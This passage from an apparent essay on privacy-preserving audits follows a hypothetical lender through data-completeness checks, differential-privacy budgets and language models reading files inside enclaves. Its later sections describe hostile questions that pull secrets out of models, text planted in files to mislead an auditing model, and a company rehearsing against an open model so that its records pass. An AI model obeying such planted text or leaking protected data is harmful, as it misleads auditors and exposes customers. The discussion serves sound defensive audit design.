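An auditor could start by comparing the lender's data with those of a credit reference agency, which records each time a lender checks an applicant's credit history. If the agency shows 100,000 checks and the lender reports only 98,245 decisions, someone has to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, such as applicants withdrawing. The agency will have no record of people whom the lender refused without a credit check.

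Social media researchers have made this kind of comparison using people's own feeds. *How we investigated Facebook's most popular content* (The Markup, 2021) used a panel of Facebook users who shared what appeared in their feeds. It counted how many panellists saw links to each website, the same measure Facebook used in its own report, and got a similar top 20. The panel was tiny compared with Facebook's 220 million US users, but the agreement is some evidence that Facebook's published ranking was right.

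Another comparison gave a much worse result. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, tested how complete these data were. They used two test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that TikTok recommended around the 2024 US presidential election and Instagram around the 2025 German federal election. They then searched for the same posts with the companies' official research tools.

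Researchers using TikTok's and Meta's data-access tools could retrieve only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts they looked for. For the posts they found, the tools provided 17% of TikTok's data fields and 42% of Instagram's. Some posts were missing because of rules about which posts researchers could see, including Meta's minimum number of followers for an account. The European Commission has preliminarily found both companies in breach of the law, partly because their tools leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

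The two accounts mostly interacted with political posts, so the percentages may not apply to either platform as a whole. Both companies have also changed their rules several times since. But this was a better check than Giglietto could make, because the companies did not prepare all the data being compared. A platform could defeat the check only by recognising the test accounts and treating them differently.

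Completeness also affects fairness audits. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates audits with different kinds of data. Auditors with comprehensive data were very unlikely to misjudge a gap between groups, while those with incomplete data were more likely to underestimate it. A finding of discrimination from incomplete data is therefore more credible than a finding of none. But missing data can also make a problem look bigger, as happened when users were missing from Facebook's data.

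### Unannounced visits and test applicants

Some people leave no record, such as those whom one branch told not to bother applying. They have no application number, receipt or credit check. An auditor could look for them by arriving unannounced and reading the appointment diary, or could send test applicants to the branch and note what the staff tell them. Test applicants need no access to the lender's files, so using them doesn't create another overseer with sensitive data.

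An embedded evaluator who visits regularly can also confirm that the approved test is still connected to the system serving customers, and look for systems the company never mentioned. But the evaluator can check only on the days they visit. If the lender used an unapproved model on 10 of its 250 working days, 12 random visits a year would have about a 39% chance of catching it in use. Logging every model that runs would help, but the auditor would then have to ask whether the logs are complete.

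### How each side explains the Facebook error

Giglietto found Facebook's error from outside the company because he had something to compare the data with. Facebook's own employees had all the access they needed and did not correct the error for two years. Supporters of direct access blame the error on researchers being unable to see how the company prepared its data, and an auditor inside Facebook might have found the step that removed half of the users. But access would have helped only if someone had used it to check whether any users were missing.

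Supporters of proofs can fairly reply that false records also fool auditors who read them, and that customers with receipts can contradict the records a company has committed to. Supporters of enclaves would add that an enclave can write the log as it serves customers, so no employee has to extract the data and possibly omit some. This would protect the records of customers served through the enclave, but not of those served elsewhere.

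People who favour dividing control offer the most direct way to detect missing records, because their method can compare two hidden lists without revealing either. The lender and the credit agency could split their lists among several hosts, as the Estonian tax board and education ministry did with their records. The hosts could then count the people who appear on the agency's list but not on the lender's, and disclose only that number. This would cover all 100,000 applicants rather than a sample of 300.

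Everyone must now trust the credit agency, which could be wrong or could be paid by the lender to keep quiet. Taking part gives neither the agency nor the applicants new access to sensitive information, because the agency already has its records and applicants already know whether they got their loans. A lender that wanted to hide 1,755 refusals would have to fool or corrupt the agency, and could still be caught if any refused applicant had kept a receipt.

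## Can an auditor ask the right questions without learning too much?

A count of people who appear on the credit agency's list but not on the lender's would expose deleted refusals, but only if somebody thinks to ask for it. Supporters of direct access and supporters of privacy-preserving audits also disagree about how to handle this. With a fixed test plan, the lender knows exactly what information will be revealed, but the audit will miss any problem nobody foresaw. An auditor who is allowed to ask anything can follow up on something odd, as the one who opened the appointment diary did, but she can also use that freedom to learn about individual borrowers.

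### How a few harmless answers can expose one customer

Suppose the lender's files stay in an enclave and the auditor may ask any yes-or-no question about them. She wants to know which applicant owes the most money. She asks whether that person's application number is above 50,000, then keeps halving the remaining range with each question. Seventeen answers can distinguish 2^17, or 131,072, possibilities, which is enough to single out one of the 100,000 applicants. She could then use an eighteenth question to ask whether that person has missed a payment.

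Totals can also reveal facts about individuals. Suppose the auditor asks how many applicants in the second group got a loan, and the answer is 27,500. She then asks for the same total without Maria, whose application number she knows. If the answer is 27,499, Maria got her loan, and if it is still 27,500, the lender refused her. The Estonian tax board's rule of releasing figures only for groups of at least three people would not prevent this, because both totals cover about 50,000 people.

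Here the answers reveal the secret even though the software ran correctly, so proofs and enclaves don't help. The missing protection is output privacy. Trask and colleagues note that people used to rely on deleting sensitive details, or on threatening legal action against anyone who reconstructed them. But someone with enough other information can sometimes restore names deleted from a database, and deleting personal details from a medical scan can make it useless for cancer research.

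### Differential privacy and its budget

The main modern tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon), and smaller values protect people better. Take two versions of the lender's records that are identical except for Maria's outcome. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair of versions and any set of possible answers *S*,

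P(answer in *S*, first version) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in *S*, second version).

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing Maria's outcome can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about her.

For a count, the usual method is to add a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution, a peaked curve with height (ε/2)e^(−ε|*x*|). Changing one applicant's outcome changes the true count by at most 1. Shifting the curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit set by the definition. The noise has scale 1/ε and standard deviation √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1.

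The auditor's two totals might now be 27,491 and 27,518, which tells her nothing useful about Maria. The noise barely affects the audit, because an error of 14 approvals in a group of 50,000 is 0.03 percentage points. The measured gap depends on two noisy counts, so its standard deviation is 0.04 points, and the lender's 7-point gap would come out between 6.9 and 7.1 about 98% of the time.

However, the auditor could ask for each total 10,000 times and average the answers. The noise in each average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and Maria's outcome would be visible again. To prevent this, the test plan sets a privacy budget. The ε values of the answers add up, and when their sum reaches the limit, the system stops answering. The table shows what happens if the lender sets the limit at 1 and the auditor divides it equally among the answers. It assumes the lender has 100 branches,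 each with 500 applicants from each group.

| Number of questions about the gap | ε for each question | Standard deviation for the whole lender | Standard deviation for one branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.4 points | 40 points |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 points | 400 points |

Asking ten questions about the whole lender would make the answers only slightly less accurate, while asking a thousand would make them nearly worthless. But if every applicant used only one branch, asking for the gap at all 100 branches would reveal no more about any applicant than asking for it at one, because each person's record affects only one of the answers.

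### When the noise would hide a real fault

Noise matters most in close cases and small groups. At ε = 0.1, a lender whose true gap was 5.05 points would appear to pass about 9% of the time. A single branch with a true gap of 7 points would appear to pass about 28% of the time, and one with a true gap of 3 points would appear to fail just as often.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour et al., 2025) suggests that this problem is manageable for large companies. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits in which they added noise to tables of a model's correct and incorrect decisions. With more than 5,000 records, estimates were still reliable when ε was as low as 0.05, but with 1,000 records ε had to be about 0.5. They consider values below 0.05 unlikely in practice.

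A harder problem is that differential privacy hides any one person's record, whether or not it contains evidence of wrongdoing. If the lender rigged a single decision for a friend, a count with this much noise would not show it. To find out, the auditor would have to read the file or hear from someone who knew.

The lender also must not draw the noise itself. If its true gap was 5.05 points, it could keep drawing until the result fell below 5. Instead, the program in the enclave can draw the noise once.

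How an auditor divides the budget can also influence the company. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) considers an auditor who decides how much of the budget to spend on each statistic and how much to investigate each result. The company sees this plan before it chooses which problems to fix. A lender in this position would have good reason to close a gap in approval rates that the auditor will measure precisely and ignore a gap in interest rates that the auditor will measure badly.

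*P2NIA* (2025) proposes a way to avoid counting questions. The company uses its records to generate a single differentially private dataset, such as one describing synthetic people, and gives it to the auditor. Further analysis of that dataset does not weaken the privacy guarantee, so the auditor can study it for years and test ideas nobody had beforehand. But the auditor can use it only for questions about the information it includes, and the company prepares it. The lender could build it from falsified records or leave out the appointment diaries.

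### How far would noisy counts have taken the auditor?

An auditor can do some exploring even with noisy counts. The auditor who opened the appointment diary had first noticed that one branch refused unusually few applicants from the second group. An ordinary branch would refuse about 225 of its 500 applicants from that group. If this branch refused 10, it would still stand out after noise with a standard deviation of 14 was added to the count, and checking all 100 branches this way would count as only one question.

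Next, she read the diary. A count could not replace that unless someone had already sorted the entries into people who decided not to apply and people whom staff had discouraged. A search for "wasting your time" would miss an entry that said "told her to try elsewhere". Supporters of direct access can fairly object that differential privacy protects statistics, but much of an audit consists of reading.

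### A language model as the reader

A language model could read the hidden data inside an enclave and give the auditor only short answers. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed this in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), under the name "trusted capable model environments". The parties agree on a model, a written instruction, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' private data insecurely. The model examines the company's code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO".

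This resembles the bomb-sniffing dog, which Trask and colleagues gave as an example of an older way to limit information. The dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. The model must also keep nothing from one use to the next and be good enough at the task for everyone to rely on it, and information must leave only by the agreed route.

The advantage over an ordinary enclave program is that nobody has to turn the question into exact rules. The lender and the auditor could agree on the question "Did staff discourage anyone from applying?" But nobody can prove the answer correct, because "discourage" has no exact definition. Shumailov and colleagues, who were all at Google, accept that this makes their guarantees weaker than those of cryptography.

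They also ran a small test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model Google has long since replaced, checked whether solutions to a colouring puzzle followed the rules. It was right only 35% of the time, but it did better at writing a program to do the check. A sensible audit would therefore use ordinary code to count approvals and a model to read diaries.

Another use is checking secret software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a language model in an enclave that looks for weaknesses and backdoors in private code and produces a score. The enclave attaches the score to the code's hash, so anyone who later deals with a program with that hash knows the audit covered it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest something similar for the hidden parts of an enclave's own program, though they call the result a "soft guarantee" because the model could miss a backdoor. This could have helped in the Gemini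 test, where the evaluators had to accept some of Google's code without inspecting it.

### How Agentic Witnessing works

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) describes a full audit of this kind and tests a prototype. He works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. For the lender, the audit would run as follows.

1. The lender hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so it cannot change a file once the audit has started.
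2. A program that uses a language model starts in an enclave, and both sides check its attestation.
3. The outside auditor sends a question. The model can list the files, search them and open any that it needs, up to an agreed number of requests.
4. The model answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks anything else.
5. The lender's system and the enclave both sign a running hash of everything that passes between them, which fixes a record of what the model read.

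The outside auditor also uses an AI system, which breaks a broad question into small ones and chooses each based on the previous answers, so nobody has to plan the whole search in advance. The system might begin with "Do the files include appointment diaries?" and continue with "Do any entries describe visitors who left without applying?" The model's reasons go into a log that only the lender can decrypt.

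Rowstron limits leaks by limiting the number of questions. Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most 2 bits of information, which means 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a company's code or a 256-bit encryption key, but it takes only 17 bits to single out one of the lender's customers. Even if the model answered only "true" or "false", 40 questions would be enough to find two particular people and ask three more questions about each. The limit therefore protects large secrets much better than individuals. Rowstron suggests that the data holder could also approve each question before the model answers it, which would prevent this kind of search but restore the data holder's power to refuse.

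### How accurate was it?

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers with public code, which he treated as private. The system had to decide whether the code did what the paper described and whether it had produced the paper's results. It also had to judge whether the code was complete, tested and good enough for real use, and whether its cryptography was correct. He then repeated the test but gave the questioner the wrong paper for each set of code.

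| Question | With the right paper | With the wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the results came from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Three questions about the quality of the code | 63 answers | 18 of the 63 answers changed |

The system never mistook the wrong paper for the right one. Rowstron checked the five unexpected answers it gave for the right papers, and they seemed correct to him. In one case, the published code appeared to be an empty skeleton. The system also reported that his own code lacked a limit on questions, which an early draft of his paper described but he had not yet added.

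The results for quality are much less reassuring. The code was the same in both runs, and the three questions were not about the paper, yet 29% of the answers changed. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases and suggests reporting probabilities instead of single words. That would help, but a lender could reasonably object to a penalty based on an answer that might change the next day. Deciding whether "you'd be wasting your time" was discrimination is much more like judging quality than checking whether code matches a paper.

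Rowstron also had a separate coding tool, Gemini CLI, review the answers with full access to the code. It disputed 11 of them, all about quality. In one case, it found no sign of the insecure homemade cryptography that the system had reported. This was a weak check because both systems used Google's Gemini models and could make the same mistakes. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

The test also showed little about secrecy. Rowstron simulated the enclave because his computer lacked the necessary hardware. The model ran on an outside company's servers, which received parts of the files. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but he judged small models not yet good enough. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

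### What leaks when the model answers in sentences

An auditor who is told only "true" will want to know which branch was responsible and what staff said. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) tested what happens when a model in a real enclave is allowed to answer in free text. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and marked certain names, places and dates in the documents as secret.

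The models rarely revealed the secrets when answering ordinary questions about a document, but two of the three always did when the questions were designed to extract them. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. This reduced the leak rate to between 0% and 5% across their tests.

That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for an audit. If each hostile question has a 5% chance of extracting something, 40 questions have an 87% chance of doing so at least once. Even at 1%, the chance is 33%. The true rate could be higher. Duddu and He describe their figures as a lower bound because the software that marked the secrets will have missed some. The model that searched the results for paraphrased leaks was also the same type as the one that had checked the answers, so both may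 have missed the same leaks.

Searching many files is also slow, because the system has to hide which ones it needs. Someone who runs the machine may be able to tell which files the model opens, even without reading them. When the system fetched only the most relevant files, an observer could pick out the right one 63% of the time. Duddu and He reduce this to 5% by having the model go through every file in the same order. At 1.9 to 3.2 seconds a file, going through the lender's 100,000 files would take between two and four days. Several questions can share one pass, but Duddu and He say the method becomes impractical above about that size.

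### Signed plans, one-bit answers and appeals

An open-source prototype from 2026 takes a stricter approach. The two sides sign a plan that lists the input data, each step and the permitted outputs. Each step is either ordinary code or an instruction to a named open model. The last step can be ordinary code that releases a single bit, so each run can reveal only one yes-or-no answer, even if the model goes wrong.

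A signed plan also limits the auditor. An AI company that scans customers' conversations for attempts to make biological weapons could use the same system to look for political opinions by changing one sentence of its instructions. Customers would have no way to tell. If customers have signed the plan, the enclave rejects any question outside the agreed scope. In the prototype's main example, a user uploads her conversations with an AI model, and the company can learn only what share of them concern work.

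The prototype has an appeals process for false alarms. Suppose the model flags a diary entry that reads "told J. not to bother coming in", and the lender says J. delivers the stationery. The lender can then have the enclave run a second agreed question, such as whether other entries show J. making deliveries. If they do, the enclave withdraws the flag, and the auditor never sees the diary. The lender could abuse the process by trying one excuse after another, so a public log records every appeal, including rejected ones.

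The designers argue that appeals allow the model to be more sensitive, since the company has a good reason to correct any false alarm. That seems right for alarms that can be resolved with documents. But their claim that the process can resolve almost any dispute goes too far, because an innocent lender may have no written record of who J. was. Also, no one appeals when the model misses a real violation, because the people affected never learn that it checked.

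The prototype runs its example plans in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for real secrets. Visitors to the demonstration can sign in as both sides and see each side's data. Also, nobody with a strong reason to cheat has tried to defeat the prototype.

### Who audits the model?

A model in an enclave is another overseer that sees everything, so someone has to check it. It is much easier to test than a person, because a supervisor can copy it, run it on thousands of invented diaries with planted violations, and repeat any question as often as necessary. The model also has no career to protect and no memory of the files once the enclave shuts down.

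In Rowstron's prototype, the data holder supplies the account for the outside model and chooses which model to use. This lets the holder avoid sending files to a company it does not trust. It also gives the holder influence over its own audit, as when a listed company chooses its accountants, so the auditor would need to approve the choice.

The most serious difficulty is that the data holder can study the model too. People can fully check an enclave's program only if the model is open, and anyone can download an open model. The lender could run an identical copy on its own computers, test different versions of its records, and submit only a version that passed. No company can rehearse like this with a human auditor. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models give attackers this advantage. The lender also controls what the model reads, and if the lender passes, it may never have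 to show the files to anyone.

The prototype's designers have two replies. First, the plan could approve several models and let the enclave pick one at random when the audit starts. If the lender's files would mislead two of five approved models, the lender would have a 40% chance of success. This helps less if the models share weaknesses, because files that mislead one may then mislead them all. Second, each side could add its own filter, which the other side cannot inspect or practise against. The lender would then have to let code it has not read examine its files, so the enclave would have to stop the filter from changing anything or releasing more than a tiny output.

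A dishonest lender could also plant text in its files meant to influence the model rather than inform a human reader. Rowstron doesn't think a system can screen out all such text without damaging the audit, because the model has to read the files as they are. He relies on deterrence instead. The lender must plant the text before the audit, and its signature then covers a record showing that the model read it, which would be evidence against the lender if the deception were discovered.

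This deterrent would work well in a dispute that reached a court. It is weaker in an ordinary audit, because the lender keeps the record private and someone has to be suspicious before asking for it. Rowstron adds that the auditor could ask the model whether the files contain planted text, but a model that has been misled may get that wrong too. He also checked the protocol's design with formal methods, which confirmed that planted text always ends up in the signed record but cannot show that the model's verdict is right.

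### An evaluator who finds the questions and keeps coming back

The prototype's designers also propose combining a human evaluator with sealed tests. The evaluator gets access to a company's data and part of its code, and works out which questions to ask. She turns each into a test that runs regularly in an enclave and releases very little information, perhaps one bit a week. She returns periodically to confirm that the tests are still connected to the systems the company really uses, and to look for new questions. At an AI company, one test might check whether it had trained a model on personal data.

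At the lender, the auditor would read the diaries once and discover that staff were turning people away. She and the lender would then sign a plan to ask every week whether any of that week's diary entries showed staff discouraging someone from applying. She would get 52 answers a year, but she could not change the question in response to them, so she could not use them to single out one borrower.

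An auditor who returned for a week every three months would have access to the files for about 20 working days a year, compared with 250 for one based there permanently. This would reduce the opportunities for misuse, but perhaps not in proportion, because copying a file takes only a moment. She would still need supervision while in the building.

The sealed test would also go out of date. Once staff knew that a model was reading the diaries, they could discourage people by phone and write nothing down, and the weekly answer would always be "no". If she visited every three months, a new practice would continue for about six weeks on average before her next visit, and she might miss it then. More frequent visits would shorten the delay but give her more access.

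Parts of this arrangement already exist. METR's staff have broad access inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's evaluators could set up hidden tests that continue after they leave. A company would find it harder to rehearse for a hidden test than for one set out in a signed plan, but it cannot check what the evaluators are looking for. An enclave that released only one bit a week would make such a test easier to accept, because it would reveal at most 52 yes-or-no answers a year.
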